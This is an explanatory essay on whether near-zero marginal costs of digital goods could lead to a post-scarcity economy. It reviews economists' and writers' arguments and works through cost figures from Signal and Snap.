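# Digital goods with near-zero marginal cost and the case for a post-scarcity economy

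## What do marginal cost, digital good and post-scarcity mean?

A digital good is a product made of information, such as a song file, a computer program or the content of a website. The first copy can take years of work and millions of dollars, but the next takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing. Since the 1990s, the internet has carried such copies to anyone with a connection. A post-scarcity economy is, loosely, one in which goods are so plentiful that people no longer struggle to get what they need. Several writers, including the American author Jeremy Rifkin, have argued that the falling costs of digital goods will spread to much of the rest of the economy and bring abundance.

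Most key terms in the argument for a post-scarcity economy have technical meanings in economics that differ from their everyday ones. "Cheap" can refer to a price, an average cost or the cost of one more unit. "Free" can mean that nobody charges for a good or that nobody gives anything up for it. The argument looks strong or hopeless depending on which meanings a reader has in mind.

### Fixed, average and marginal cost

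A fixed cost does not depend on the number of users. The programmers who write the first version of an app earn the same wages whether ten people install it or ten million. Marginal cost is the extra cost of supplying one more unit or serving one more user. Average cost is total cost divided by the number of units or users.

Average cost can be much higher than marginal cost. Suppose a company spends $600,000 a year on the people who write and maintain its app, plus 30 cents a year for each customer who uses it. Its average cost per customer is $60.30 with 10,000 customers and 36 cents with 10 million. In both cases its marginal cost is 30 cents, and it would lose $600,000 a year if it charged exactly that.

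The 30 cents is an average, because the app's owner has to pay for whole computers. Suppose the app runs on servers, computers that answer users' requests over a network, and each server costs $3,000 a year and can handle 10,000 users. If the only server already has 9,000 users, one more adds a little electricity and data traffic, but the 10,001st user requires a second server.

| Users | Servers | Server bill per year | Bill per user | Cost of the next user |
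|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 1 | $3,000 | 33 cents | almost nothing |
| 10,000 | 1 | $3,000 | 30 cents | $3,000 |
| 10,001 | 2 | $6,000 | 60 cents | almost nothing |
| 20,000 | 2 | $6,000 | 30 cents | $3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | $300,000 | 30 cents | $3,000 |

Short-run marginal cost is the cost of adding one user when there is spare capacity. For the 9,001st user, it is almost nothing. Long-run marginal cost also includes the cost of the capacity needed for growth. Here, the 10,001st user requires a new server costing $3,000 a year, but that server can carry 10,000 users, so the added capacity costs 30 cents per user per year.

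Both figures are right. Admitting one more visitor tonight costs almost nothing, but growing from one million users to two million costs $300,000 a year for a hundred more servers. It is therefore a mistake to use the cost of one more visitor to predict the cost of a million more users.

Marginal cost also depends on whether the extra user stays. *Marginal Costs and Investment Under Uncertain Demand* distinguishes temporary from permanent demand. If a firm has idle capacity and no operating costs, a temporary increase in demand costs it nothing, because its investment plans don't change. A permanent increase changes those plans and so adds to cost. If the 9,001st user signs up permanently, the company buys its second server sooner.

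Thirty cents per user per year is a low estimate because it assumes full servers. An operator that keeps half its capacity free for busy evenings pays 60 cents. Even at 30 cents each, a billion users cost $300 million a year.

Electricity economists have worried about this for decades, since a power station, like a server, costs a lot to install and may cost little to run. *Analysis of Short-Run and Long-Run Marginal Costs of Generation* (Homaei, Roussanaly and Tomasgard, 2024) uses a small model with two kinds of generator and two time periods. In the model, when short-run and long-run marginal cost differ, a price equal to the short-run cost does not guarantee that the owner recovers the investment. Other studies reviewed in the paper are more optimistic about cost recovery, because a more expensive generator often sets the market price and the owner of a cheaper one keeps the difference.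 A company whose servers are identical and half empty earns no such margin. If it charges its short-run marginal cost, it takes in almost nothing to cover its bill of $3,000 per server.

### Rival and non-rival goods

Copying is cheap because information is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it does not leave less for others. The American economist Paul Romer distinguished rival from non-rival goods in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). A sandwich is rival, but the recipe for it is not. In Romer's example, a firm puts 10,000 hours of engineering into a design for a computer disk drive, then builds a $10 million factory and hires 100 workers to make 100,000 drives a year. To make 200,000, it needs another factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design.

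A good can be non-rival and still be unavailable to some people. Romer treats excludability, the owner's ability to keep other people from using a good, as separate from rivalry and dependent on both law and technology. Copyright and encryption can make a program excludable while it remains non-rival, so a company can charge $50 for it even though it can't run out.

Some intangible things are rival. Romer points out that the ability to add belongs to a particular human body. That body cannot be in two places at once, and training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. This matters for any claim about abundance, because much of what people buy is a skilled person's time.

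In their survey *Digital Economics*, Goldfarb and Tucker (2019) treat non-rivalry, rather than low marginal cost, as the main change when information became digital. In simple models, a seller with zero marginal cost sets its price much as any other seller does. But anyone with a digital file, not just the company that made it, can now copy it without loss and pass it on, unless law or technology prevents this.

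Only the file is non-rival, though. A million people can watch a film on a streaming service without changing it, but each viewer uses server time, electricity and bandwidth (the amount of data a connection can carry each second), which are all rival. When a server is full, one more viewer either slows the stream for the others or requires the company to buy another machine.

Romer called non-rivalry an idealisation because a design has to be stored on something physical, such as paper or a disk. The idealisation does no harm in a theory of economic growth, because copying a design costs next to nothing compared with creating it. But running a whole service can take more resources than creating it. The app in the example costs $600,000 a year to write and maintain at any scale, while its servers cost $3,000 a year for 10,000 users and $3 million a year for 10 million. Goldfarb and Tucker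 observe that crowded networks could in principle make sending data expensive, but that this had not been a problem in practice up to 2019.

### Scarcity and free goods

In economics, scarcity means that having more of one thing requires having less of another, whereas in ordinary speech "scarce" means rare. The British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) gave the classic statement in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, which defined economics as the study of how people use "scarce means which have alternative uses". Howson (2020), in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance*, notes that the essay is often credited with what is still the most widely used definition of economics.

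For Robbins, scarcity arises when people want several things, lack the time or means to get them all, and could use the same time or means for more than one purpose, so they have to choose. Being rare does not make something scarce. Bad eggs are rarer than good ones, but only good eggs are scarce, because there are not enough for everyone who wants one. Robbins also borrowed an example from Winston Churchill, who ran Britain's munitions ministry when the First World War ended at 11 a.m. on 11 November 1918. The country's half-finished guns were wealth at five to eleven and an embarrassment ten minutes later, although the guns themselves had not changed.

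Scarcity could therefore shrink if people had more means or if they wanted less. The same stock of goods might be more than a community of ascetics could use, yet leave a community of pleasure-seekers feeling poor.

The opportunity cost of something is what a person must give up to have it. Economists call a good free if its opportunity cost is zero. Robbins's example is air. Except in unusual circumstances, a person can breathe a little more of it without anyone giving anything up.

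A good with a price of zero is not necessarily a free good, meaning one that a person can use without depriving anyone of anything. A shop that gives away biscuits to attract customers still uses flour, ovens and a baker's time. A video site that charges viewers nothing runs on machines, power and staff that could have done other work, and somebody, usually an advertiser, pays for them. Viewers also give up time they could have spent on something else. Conversely, a nearly free good can have a price. Once an author has finished a novel, one more reader uses only a moment of server time, yet the e-book may cost $15. Part of that price goes towards the year the author spent writing, which could also have gone to other work.

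### The two senses of post-scarcity

In its strong, literal sense, post-scarcity would mean that nobody has to give up anything to have more of any good. Robbins had already imagined living creatures whose wants are so limited that all goods are free to them. Human wants are not so limited, and even if factories and farms could produce without limit, people would still have only 24 hours in a day. Someone with free access to every film ever made can watch only one or two in an evening and has to pass over the rest.

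In the weak sense, which most writers on the subject use, post-scarcity means that everyone can easily meet their basic needs and many of their other wants, though some things stay scarce. The British economist John Maynard Keynes gave an early and still influential version of this idea in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written as the Great Depression set in. He expected living standards in what he called progressive countries to be four to eight times as high a century later. He reasoned that capital growing by 2 per cent a year would multiply seven and a half times in a hundred years, and he estimated the yearly gain in technical efficiency at more than 1 per cent. If there were no important wars and no important rise in population, he thought the "economic problem" might be solved, or within sight of solution, by 2030.

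Keynes used "the economic problem" to mean the struggle for subsistence, and his claim that it could end rests on a distinction between absolute and relative needs. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours have. Keynes thought people could satisfy these needs, to the point where they would prefer to spend their energies on something other than getting richer. People satisfy relative needs only by rising above others, and these needs may have no limit because the standard rises with general wealth.

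Keynes's economic problem is much narrower than Robbins's. Keynes thought that people who had solved it would share the remaining work, perhaps in a fifteen-hour week, and then face their permanent problem of how to use their leisure well. But choosing how to spend limited time is still an economic choice under the definition Robbins published two years later.

Keynes's forecast has been partly right so far. Income per head in the United States is now well over four times its 1930 level, but a full-time job there still takes about forty hours a week. Wants may have grown along with incomes. Keynes was also forecasting an average, which can rise eightfold while some people still cannot pay the rent, whereas the weak sense of post-scarcity concerns everyone.

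Current writing about artificial intelligence repeats the weak version. *AI and the Economy* (2026) expects AI to make information, design, analysis and many other kinds of knowledge work available at very low marginal cost, while land, energy, physical resources and human time remain limited. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) counts a cheap good as abundant only if total spending on it also dwindles, which need not happen when people respond to a lower price by using far more.

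Whether digital goods can bring about a post-scarcity economy therefore depends on the sense of "post-scarcity". In the strong sense they cannot, however little a copy costs, because copying a file does not create more time or land. In the weak sense the question is open, and the answer depends mostly on whether people on low incomes, as well as those on average incomes, can easily afford non-digital goods and services such as housing, food, heating and care when they are ill.

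## How does the argument get from cheap copies to the end of scarcity?

The claim that digital goods will bring a post-scarcity economy joins several separate claims, and a person can accept one of them and reject the next. In its strongest form the argument has four steps:

1. The marginal cost of digital goods is near zero.
2. Competition drives the price of a good down to its marginal cost, so digital goods become free or almost free.
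3. A good with a price of zero is no longer scarce.
4. Energy, manufactured goods and services will go the same way, as information becomes a larger part of what it takes to produce them.

Five writers supply most of the reasoning. Chris Anderson, then editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, wrote about prices on the web for business readers in *Free* (2009). Jeremy Rifkin (2014) went much further in *The Zero Marginal Cost Society* and forecast the eclipse of capitalism. The Stanford law professor Mark Lemley (2015) asked in *IP in a World Without Scarcity* what role patents and copyright should have once many goods stop being scarce. The British journalist Paul Mason (2015), writing from the left, argued in *The End of Capitalism Has Begun* that information technology was already undermining the market. The article accompanied his book *PostCapitalism*. The venture capitalist Albert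 Wenger made a related case in *World After Capital*, whose chapter *Digital Technology* covers the cost of copies.

All five accept that copies cost almost nothing. They disagree about the steps after that, and Rifkin and Lemley come closest to accepting all four.

### Why copies should become free

Anderson's evidence was the falling cost of processing power, storage and bandwidth, which online services run on. A transistor, the tiny switch used to build computer chips, cost $10 in 1961. By 2009 Intel was selling a chip with about 2 billion transistors for around $300, or 0.000015 cents per transistor. Storage and bandwidth were getting cheaper even faster. Wenger's argument doesn't rely on this trend. He reasons that once a file is online, one more copy costs nothing because the servers, network connections and users' devices are already running.

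Wenger is describing short-run marginal cost. The next copy is almost free today. Anderson's trend also applies to long-run marginal cost, because each new server does more work for the same money, so the capacity for the next million copies keeps getting cheaper. The total bill doesn't necessarily fall, though. Intel's customers in 2009 had to buy whole chips at $300, because nobody could buy a single transistor for a fraction of a cent.

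Anderson and Rifkin both recognized that "near zero" is not zero. The subtitle of Anderson's chapter on falling costs claims that zero is inevitable for anything that halves in price each year. Halving never reaches zero, and in the text Anderson makes a more modest claim. Once a cost is low enough, a company gains more by ignoring it than by counting it, so "it pays to round down". Rifkin makes a similar concession in a passage quoted in *The Myth of Free*, by the American law professor John Newman (2018). Even after society has paid for the infrastructure, Rifkin writes, "there will always be some costs" in generating and distributing information and energy, which is why the book always uses the term "near zero".

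The idea that low costs lead to low prices comes from a nineteenth-century model of competition. In 1838 the French mathematician Antoine Cournot described firms that compete by choosing how much to produce, and that hold back output to keep prices up. In 1883 Joseph Bertrand, also a French mathematician, reworked the model so that firms choose their prices instead. Suppose two websites sell the same recording for $5, and each copy costs them one cent to send. If one site cuts its price to $4.90, it takes all the customers. The other then cuts its price to $4.80, and each has a reason to keep undercutting until the price is about one cent.

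This works only if the sellers offer the same thing and don't collude. Anderson thought the web came closer to these conditions than any earlier market, and concluded that free was "the inevitable endpoint" of pricing online. Microsoft was an obvious counterexample, since it charged about $300 for its Office programs on disks that cost a dollar or two to make. Anderson replied that Office had little real competition, because people needed the program their colleagues used in order to exchange files. Anderson added that when one product is much better than the others for a particular buyer, the price depends on what it is worth to that buyer, and marginal cost matters little.

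Those exceptions cover a good deal of the software business. Anderson expected them to matter less over time, because piracy was spreading and online shops had unlimited room to stock competing products. Google, despite its dominance, was giving its word processor away.

Rifkin sees a basic contradiction of capitalism in the same process. In *The End of the Capitalist Era, and What Comes Next* (2014), an excerpt from the book, he argues that competition rewards firms for raising productivity and cutting prices until marginal costs are so low that there is little left to charge for, and profit disappears because markets have worked well.

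Wenger accepts that digital copies cost almost nothing to make but doubts that they will be priced that low. In the chapter's main example, a pizzeria discovers how to make an extra pizza for one cent and ship it instantly to anywhere in the world. By charging two cents, it would quickly gain a global monopoly. The best price for society would be one cent, since that would feed the hungry and still cover the cost of each pizza. But a monopolist would probably charge more and try to keep competitors out. Wenger thinks digital markets are already in this position, since an extra video view costs nothing to supply and a few companies dominate the business.

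This is a serious problem for the argument because it makes near-zero marginal cost a cause of monopoly. The seller with the most customers has the lowest fixed cost per customer, and a newcomer has to pay for its own first copy before it can compete. Stronger evidence for step 1 therefore weakens the case for the competition that step 2 requires.

Newman restates the reasoning about prices as a syllogism, an argument in which a conclusion follows from two premises:

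- Marginal cost equals zero.
- Price equals marginal cost.
- Therefore, price equals zero.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion is true if both premises are. Newman rejects both premises. In Newman's view, the first overlooks the machines and energy behind every online service, and the second depends on perfect competition, an assumption that usually goes unstated.

Putting "near zero" in the first premise makes it easier to defend, but the argument then supports only the conclusion that the price is near zero. It needs a third premise, Anderson's rounding down, to get from there to "free". Newman replies that a rational firm would not ignore a cost merely because it is small. Even 30 cents per user came to $300 million a year for a billion users. A company with such a bill might still charge users nothing, but it would need another source of income, and the low cost alone would not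 explain the price.

The syllogism can also fail when its conclusion is true. Web search and email are often free, but Newman attributes this to other causes, including advertising and the poor state of online payment systems in the web's early years. A zero price is therefore weak evidence that a service costs nothing to run.

### Mason and the labour theory of value

Mason also argues that prices fall, but bases the argument on the labour theory of value, which Karl Marx developed from the work of earlier economists. In this theory, a commodity's value is the amount of labour that society normally needs to produce it, including the labour that went into its materials and machines. Value differs from price, although Marx thought that value governs prices across the economy as a whole. Mason uses the theory because mainstream economics starts from scarcity and so, in Mason's view, cannot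 deal with a good that people can copy without limit.

Writing a program takes many hours of work but copying it takes almost none, so under this theory each further copy contains almost no labour. Mason adds an idea from the "Fragment on Machines", Marx's notes from 1858. Marx imagined a machine that lasts for ever and costs nothing to build. It would add no value to the things it helped to make, and would soon lower their price, profit and labour costs. Mason argues that software comes close to being this machine. That extends the argument well beyond songs and films, since software is also used to design airliners and run factories.

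Mason does not expect prices to fall smoothly, because technology companies defend themselves by forming monopolies over information. He thinks those monopolies cannot last, and he expects a sector of free and shared production to grow alongside the market over several decades, with help from the state.

Other Marxian writers dispute whether digital information has value at all. Jakob Rigi argues that it has practically none. In Rigi's example, a program takes 100 hours to write and five minutes to copy. Since Marx measured a commodity's value by the labour needed to reproduce it, the program is worth five minutes of labour, which Rigi treats as negligible. On this view, software companies' profits are a kind of rent, like a landlord's income, drawn from value that workers elsewhere have created.

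Bryan Parkhurst, in *Digital Information and Value*, objects to both the arithmetic and the use of the single copy as the unit. Spread over 1,000 copies, 100 hours of writing comes to six minutes per copy, plus five minutes of copying. With a million copies, the writing comes to less than a second each, but the five minutes remain. If an hour of labour creates $20 of value, five minutes are worth about $1.67, and a million copies are worth about $1.67 million. Even if copying took no time, the 100 hours of writing would remain, because selling more copies only divides the same labour into smaller portions. Parkhurst points out that an ounce of whiskey has less value than a gallon, but measuring in ounces doesn't reduce the value of what is in the barrel.

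Parkhurst claims only to have shown that Rigi's case fails, and leaves open whether all digital work creates value. The objection still matters for Mason's argument. If the labour of writing software creates value, then the value of each copy can fall towards zero while the industry that writes new programs still produces a great deal of value. This is the difference between marginal and average cost again, in Marxian terms.

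Mason has other critics on the left. Joseph Choonara complains that Mason starts from Marx and then "moves off on some eccentric trajectories". *Henryk Grossmann 2.0*, a review of the book, argues that Mason overestimates the information economy, because capitalism today is also financial, industrial and dependent on fossil fuels. This objection matters even to readers with no interest in Marx, because cheaper information would leave much of such an economy unchanged.

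### From a zero price to the end of scarcity

Rifkin states the third step most boldly, claiming that abundance has replaced scarcity when additional units of a good cost almost nothing to produce. Lemley starts from the principle that things are valuable because they are scarce and become cheaper as they become more abundant. Lemley writes that the internet has already cut the cost of producing and distributing information "effectively to zero", and that other technologies promise to do the same for many physical goods. In an enthusiastic review of the article, the legal scholar David Post quotes Lemley's view that this will require a rethinking of economics as large as the one that followed the decline of farming in the nineteenth century.

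Rifkin and Lemley both infer abundance from low costs, which is a stronger argument than inferring it from low prices. A good can have a price of zero and still be scarce, as in the example of the shop with free biscuits, so cost is the relevant evidence about scarcity. Prices still matter because poor people benefit from abundance only if they can afford what is abundant.

Anderson doesn't believe that scarcity ends. Free information uses up people's attention, and Anderson quotes the American social scientist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1971 that a wealth of information creates "a poverty of attention". Anderson treats this as an instance of an old rule that every abundance creates a new scarcity. For example, readers could get the text of Anderson's book online for free, but a company that wanted Anderson to fly in and give a talk had to pay for the time. Wenger similarly argues that the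 world now has sufficient capital and that attention has become the scarce resource.

For Anderson and Wenger, then, the third step holds only for information. The law professor Salil Mehra, in *Competition Law for a Post-Scarcity World* (2016), takes the prospect of near-zero marginal costs seriously in some fields but notes that a real scarcity of basic needs remains entrenched for many people. Reaching those people depends on the fourth step.

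### Beyond information

Rifkin argues that the "Internet of Things", a network of sensors and software that links machines, vehicles, buildings and power grids, brings the marginal cost of physical goods down towards that of information. In his account, it joins the existing internet to two new ones, for energy and for transport, and businesses and households can then use the data to predict demand, waste less and share equipment. Economists had long accepted that near-zero marginal cost would disrupt music and publishing, he told Truthout's *The Leap to Biosphere Consciousness and Collaboration*, but they assumed it would not spread to physical goods.

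Solar power is Rifkin's best example. Sunlight costs nothing, so a household with panels on its roof can generate another unit of electricity almost for free. Rifkin expected most of the world's energy to be nearly free within decades. But nearly all the cost of solar power is fixed. If a household spends $10,000 on panels that produce 5,000 kilowatt-hours a year for 25 years, its electricity costs an average of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household that can't raise the $10,000 gets none of it. Parkhurst points out in passing that solar power is also rival, because two people can't use the same unit of electricity, though they can both listen to copies of the same song.

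Rifkin's other examples in 2014 were small. About 100,000 hobbyists were making objects at home with 3D printers, which build objects in layers from a digital design, and six million students had enrolled in free online university courses. Lemley gives 3D printing more weight. In Newman's summary, Lemley expects it to do for physical goods what file sharing did for music, by separating the design of a thing from its manufacture and letting consumers make it themselves. Synthetic biology, the engineering of living cells, would do the same for living tissue, and general-purpose robots would lower the marginal cost of services.

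Anderson's version is more cautious and includes a reason. Anderson argues that costs fall fastest where the inputs are mostly ideas and only a little matter, as with a chip made of cleverly arranged sand. Any industry that comes to depend mainly on information should therefore see its costs fall similarly. For medicine, Anderson cited the cost of reading DNA, which was halving every 1.9 years. Wenger likewise predicts that near-zero marginal cost will spread to finance and education, which consist largely of information, and thinks software will make free medical diagnosis possible for everyone.

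Anderson also describes a case in which the fall in price slowed. Early in the twentieth century, assembly lines and standard parts cut the price of a car of given quality to a fifth of its level a decade before. Then the improvement slowed to a few per cent a year, because a car still needs metal, glass and workers, and cheap design could not remove those costs. The same may happen wherever information is only one of the inputs. Step 4 is therefore a forecast about particular industries, each with its own materials and labour, and it doesn't follow from steps 1 to 3.

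Rifkin allows for some of this, accepting in the excerpt from the book that some goods will keep marginal costs high enough for markets to go on supplying them at a profit. He also predicts there that capitalism will survive in a reduced role after about 2050, when shared, non-profit production becomes the main way of organising economic life. strategy+business' *Jeremy Rifkin on How to Manage a Future of Abundance* reports a horizon of around 40 years, provided climate change doesn't cut the process short.

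### "Too cheap to meter"

The best-known slogan for this kind of abundance comes from a 1954 speech by Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who told science writers that their children could expect "electrical energy too cheap to meter" in their homes. Later defenders of nuclear power said that Strauss had meant fusion, then a secret research programme. The historian Thomas Wellock, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, finds no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. The speech dealt with fission, the process in existing reactors, and a few days later Strauss told radio reporters that such cheap power might be "close at hand".

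Power companies disliked the phrase from the start. The president of a Cleveland utility called it a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. The rest paid for things like power stations and cables, which cheaper fuel did not make less expensive. Anderson similarly writes that uranium was cheap but reactors were expensive, and nuclear electricity ended up costing about as much as electricity from coal. Anderson nevertheless thought computing would succeed where nuclear power had failed, and changed the slogan to "too cheap to matter".

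More recent versions of the argument include artificial intelligence. *Scarcity, Regulation, and the Abundance Society*, by Lemley and Deven Desai, lists AI with 3D printing and synthetic biology among the technologies that could end scarcity in many industries. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a June 2025 essay that intelligence too cheap to meter was well within grasp. He reasoned that machines would take over the building of data centres, and that the cost of intelligence would then settle close to the cost of the electricity used to run those centres. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and an AI company, gives robots a larger role. At an investment forum in Washington in November 2025, he predicted that AI and humanoid robots would make work optional and, in the long run, money irrelevant.

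Altman's claim is narrower than the slogan suggests. It means AI can't cost less than the power it uses, and power is rival and still metered. Musk's prediction depends on step 4, because each additional robot, unlike another copy of a program, needs its own motors, metal and battery.

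## What does it cost an online platform to serve one more user?

Wenger is right that the next download costs a platform almost nothing, but over a year the platform's owner pays for machines, data traffic and staff, and some of those bills grow with use. Two messaging services, Signal and Snap, have published enough about their spending to quantify these costs. Signal, a non-profit, had about 50 employees in 2023, and Snap, a listed company, had about 5,000 in 2025.

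### The path of one message

Suppose Ana sends a friend a ten-second video through a messaging app. Her phone compresses the clip to about 5 megabytes, and her phone company carries it to the app's servers. Ana has paid for the phone, its electricity and the data plan, so the app's owner has spent almost nothing yet. The owner then pays for the server time to check Ana's account and look up the friend's phone, and for the storage to hold the file until that phone comes online. The owner also pays to send the file out again, which costs about 0.04 cents at 8.5 cents a gigabyte, the rate Signal paid for its call traffic in 2023. The friend's data plan covers the rest of the journey.

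Usually no employee has to do anything. But if the video fails to play on an unusual phone, the friend reports it as abusive, or a spammer takes over Ana's account, somebody has to spend time on the problem.

Growth affects these costs in different ways. The bill for outgoing data rises with every file sent. Server costs rise in steps, because a platform has to add whole machines, like the one with room for 10,000 users. Storage costs depend on how much people keep and for how long, and a platform pays to store a photo every month even if nobody looks at it again. By 2025 Snapchat's users had saved more than a trillion photos and videos in the app, and Snap had begun to sell storage plans. Programming work depends mostly on how many features, languages and kinds of phone the app supports, and very little on how many people use it.

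People who run websites for a living disagree about whether these costs are mostly fixed or variable. A 2012 post on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, disputed the idea that digital goods cost nothing to distribute, listing backups, security, round-the-clock staffing and the labelling that lets people find files. One reader replied that these costs are mostly fixed, because a journal's website costs a lot to set up but each page view adds only a tiny amount, perhaps in small steps. The post's author answered that a well-run site costs about $10 per user per year and that most of this is variable.

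The cost of running a larger publisher is different from the cost of serving one more reader. Backups and security cost more when a publisher has more articles, and a growing publisher usually gains articles and readers together. Its costs therefore rise as it grows, although one more person reading an existing article adds hardly anything.

### What Signal pays for

Signal is a free messaging app that encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. It carries no advertising and relies on donations. In November 2023, Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, and Joshua Lund estimated infrastructure costs at about $14 million a year and staff costs at about $19 million in *Privacy is Priceless, but Signal is Expensive*. They expected the total to reach roughly $50 million a year by 2025.

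| Cost | Per year | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $19 million | features, kinds of phone, rare faults |
| Registration codes | $6 million | new accounts and new phones |
| Servers | $2.9 million | requests, in steps |
| Bandwidth | $2.8 million | data sent, above all in calls |
| Storage | $1.3 million | messages and files awaiting delivery |
| Monitoring, spare capacity and maintenance | $0.7 million | the size of the system |

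Signal's server bill is good evidence for the optimists. Its servers were answering around 100,000 requests a second, or about 3 trillion a year, so the $2.9 million annual bill comes to less than a dollar per million requests. A person who caused a thousand requests a day would cost Signal about 34 cents a year in server time.

Signal's largest infrastructure cost is sending verification codes to new users by text message or phone call. Requiring a code makes it harder for spammers to open accounts in bulk, but phone companies charge for delivering each one. Whittaker and Lund believe that many phone companies have raised their rates because people now text through apps, and because app makers have to pay whatever the phone companies ask. Some phone companies also share the proceeds with fraudsters who request codes in bulk.

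The $6 million is a real cost to Signal, but much of it probably doesn't reflect resources used, because a phone network needs very little equipment or power to deliver a short text. If the price is mostly the phone company's profit, cheaper technology won't lower Signal's bill, though competition or a different way of verifying accounts might.

Calls account for most of Signal's bandwidth bill. It spent $1.7 million a year to send about 20 million gigabytes of call data, or about 8.5 cents a gigabyte. Many apps let two phones exchange call data directly, at almost no cost to the app's owner. Signal accepts a higher marginal cost to protect its users' privacy. It routes calls from people outside the recipient's contacts through its own servers, so that neither person can learn the other's internet address.

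The cost of one more user depends heavily on whether that user sends texts or makes video calls. As a rough calculation, if a text message takes 2 kilobytes, a million of them take 2 gigabytes and cost 17 cents to send, so a user who only texts could cost a fraction of a cent. A video call that uses one megabit per second in each direction makes the server send out about 0.9 gigabytes an hour, which costs nearly 8 cents. Someone who made an hour-long call like this every day would cost Signal about $28 a year in bandwidth alone.

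Research cut the cost of growth for Signal's contact-finding system, which checks who in a user's address book has Signal without revealing the address book to the company. When Signal launched the system in 2017, it needed only a few servers. As more people joined, the number climbed to nearly 600, at a cost of more than $2 million a year. Better algorithms and newer hardware then cut the number of servers to about 10, even though traffic was higher than ever.

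At the peak, each of those servers cost about $3,400 a year. Ten at that price would cost $34,000, though the newer machines may be more expensive. Signal also had to pay the engineers who made the saving, and it spends an average of $380,000 a year on each employee, including taxes, benefits and recruitment. But it pays for the research once, and the saving grows with every new user. Anderson expects this pattern wherever costs depend mainly on ideas.

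### The people behind a service

Signal's largest cost is labour, and one more user doesn't require another programmer. Fifty people maintained separate versions for Android, iPhone and desktop, ran the servers, translated the app into more than sixty languages and answered users' questions. Most of that work would be the same with half as many users.

Growth does create some work, because rare faults become common. At 100,000 requests a second, a fault that affects one request in a million occurs more than 8,000 times a day. Whittaker and Lund describe engineers writing special code to reproduce a connection problem that affected only people in particular regions who used an obscure operating system and certain internet providers. A small service could ignore such a problem because nobody would report it.

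Staff numbers also depend on the services a company chooses to offer. Whittaker and Lund compare their 50 colleagues with about 3,100 employees at the company behind LINE, a messaging app popular in Japan, and about 4,000 in the division behind KakaoTalk, its Korean counterpart. Those companies provide much more than private messaging, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much labour each user requires.

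Content moderation, which means checking what people post and removing what breaks the rules, is the clearest case of labour that grows with use. Signal avoids most of this work because it can't read its users' messages, but public platforms have to do it. In 2021 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had about 15,000 people reviewing content for roughly 2.8 billion daily users, or about one reviewer for every 190,000 users. If each reviewer cost $40,000 a year, the bill would be $600 million, or about 21 cents a year per daily user.

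Software does much of the sorting, and a person who only reads creates no posts to review. But a platform that enters a new country may need reviewers who know the language before it has many users there. The cost again rises in steps, and the cost per user is highest for the first users in a small language.

### What Snap pays per user

Snap makes Snapchat, a mostly ad-funded app for exchanging photos and videos and watching public videos. In the third quarter of 2025, Snap spent $0.85 on infrastructure per daily user. Snapchat averaged 477 million daily users that quarter, so the total was about $405 million.

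The cost per user depends on who counts as a user. Snapchat had 943 million monthly users in the same quarter, so the cost was about 43 cents each. Both this and the 85-cent figure are averages, and someone who opens the app twice a month costs far less to serve than someone who watches videos for an hour every evening.

Snap rents nearly all of its computing from other companies, and the rent has to cover their hardware, buildings, electricity, technicians and profit. The bill is therefore closer to a long-run cost than a short-run one, and it pays for some of their idle machines.

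| Quarter | Daily users | Infrastructure bill | Bill per daily user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2024 | 443 million | about $372 million | 84 cents |
| Third, 2025 | 477 million | about $405 million | 85 cents |
| Fourth, 2025 | 474 million | about $410 million | 86 cents |
| First, 2026 | 483 million | $401 million | 83 cents |

Snap's infrastructure cost per user has barely changed. The figure for the 2026 quarter is based on totals that Snap (2026) reported to investors, and the rest of the year looks similar. Snap expected to spend $1.65 billion to $1.66 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to *Snap Inc Earnings* (2026), AlphaSense's summary of the third-quarter earnings call. With about 490 million daily users, that is roughly 84 cents per user each quarter, or $3.40 a year.

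Chips and storage improved over this period, so a steady bill per user means that each user was getting more computing. Snap used most of the gains from cheaper computing to improve its product rather than lower its bill. In letters to investors, it mentioned larger models for recommending videos, more machine learning for advertising, and image generation.

Eighty-five cents is an average, and the cost of one more user may be very different. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, Snap gained 34 million daily users and its bill rose by about $33 million, or nearly a dollar for each added user. But some of that increase paid for machine learning that Snap might have bought even without new users. Training a recommendation model is largely a fixed cost, since the same model can serve 400 million people or 500 million.

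Advertising also makes it harder to tell what serving a user costs. When an analyst asked in mid-2026 why Snap had raised its forecast for infrastructure spending that year, its chief financial officer said the company wanted room to invest in its advertising platform and might not need all the money (Snap, 2026). That spending helps sell ads, but users could send and receive photos without it.

For these reasons, the average probably overstates Snap's computing cost for one more user. The average can also understate the full cost of one more user, because the infrastructure bill leaves out support staff and moderators, whose numbers tend to grow with the service, though more slowly. A new user can also cost more than an existing one. If Signal had 50 million users and sent codes for 20 million registrations a year, each registration would cost 30 cents and the rest of the infrastructure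 about 15 cents per user. The average would be 27 cents, but a new user would cost 45 cents in the first year and 15 cents in the second.

### Users who earn too little

A cost of 85 cents per user each quarter is high enough that Snap cares where its users live. In late 2025 it told investors that it was testing infrastructure changes that would lower costs in regions with "less long-term monetization potential", and warned that people there might use the app less as a result.

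Snap's revenue explains the decision. *Snapchat posts modest user increase in Q3* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Snap earned $11.07 per user in North America but only $1.13 outside North America and Europe. If a user in those other countries cost the average 84 cents, 29 cents would remain. Other direct costs, such as payments to video creators, take 16 to 17 per cent of revenue, or about 19 cents, which would leave 10 cents for salaries, research and everything else. Snap doesn't publish its costs by region, and the true cost in poorer countries is probably below the average, partly because of the cuts.

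The loss of users that Snap feared hasn't appeared in the totals. Its daily users fell by 3 million at the end of 2025, but the drop was in North America and Europe, while the number elsewhere rose from 280 million to 282 million. Snap attributed part of the decline to a cut in its marketing. By the third quarter of 2026 the app had 495 million daily users, and all of that quarter's growth came from outside North America and Europe.

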